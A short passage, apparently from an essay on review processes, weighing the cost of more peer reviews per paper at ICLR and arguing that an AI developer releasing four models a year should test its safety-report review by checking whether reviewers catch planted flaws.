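Higher agreement alone does not justify a change either, although Berker and colleagues' Aggregation by Consistency selects voting rules by agreement. The organisation should decide in advance how much it wants to reduce error rates and how much time it would spend to do so. Arbuzov and colleagues estimated this trade-off for ICLR. Raising the number of reviews per paper from 3.1 to 3.9 would take about 50 more working years for a single conference, but in their model it would raise the share of accepted papers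 that belong in the top 32% only from 58.5% to 60.8%.

A developer that releases four models a year can't run such a trial on its releases alone. Even if all four turn out well, the failure rate could be as high as 53% at 95% confidence. The developer can instead test parts of the procedure, such as whether its reviewers notice a missing experiment or a planted flaw in a safety report.
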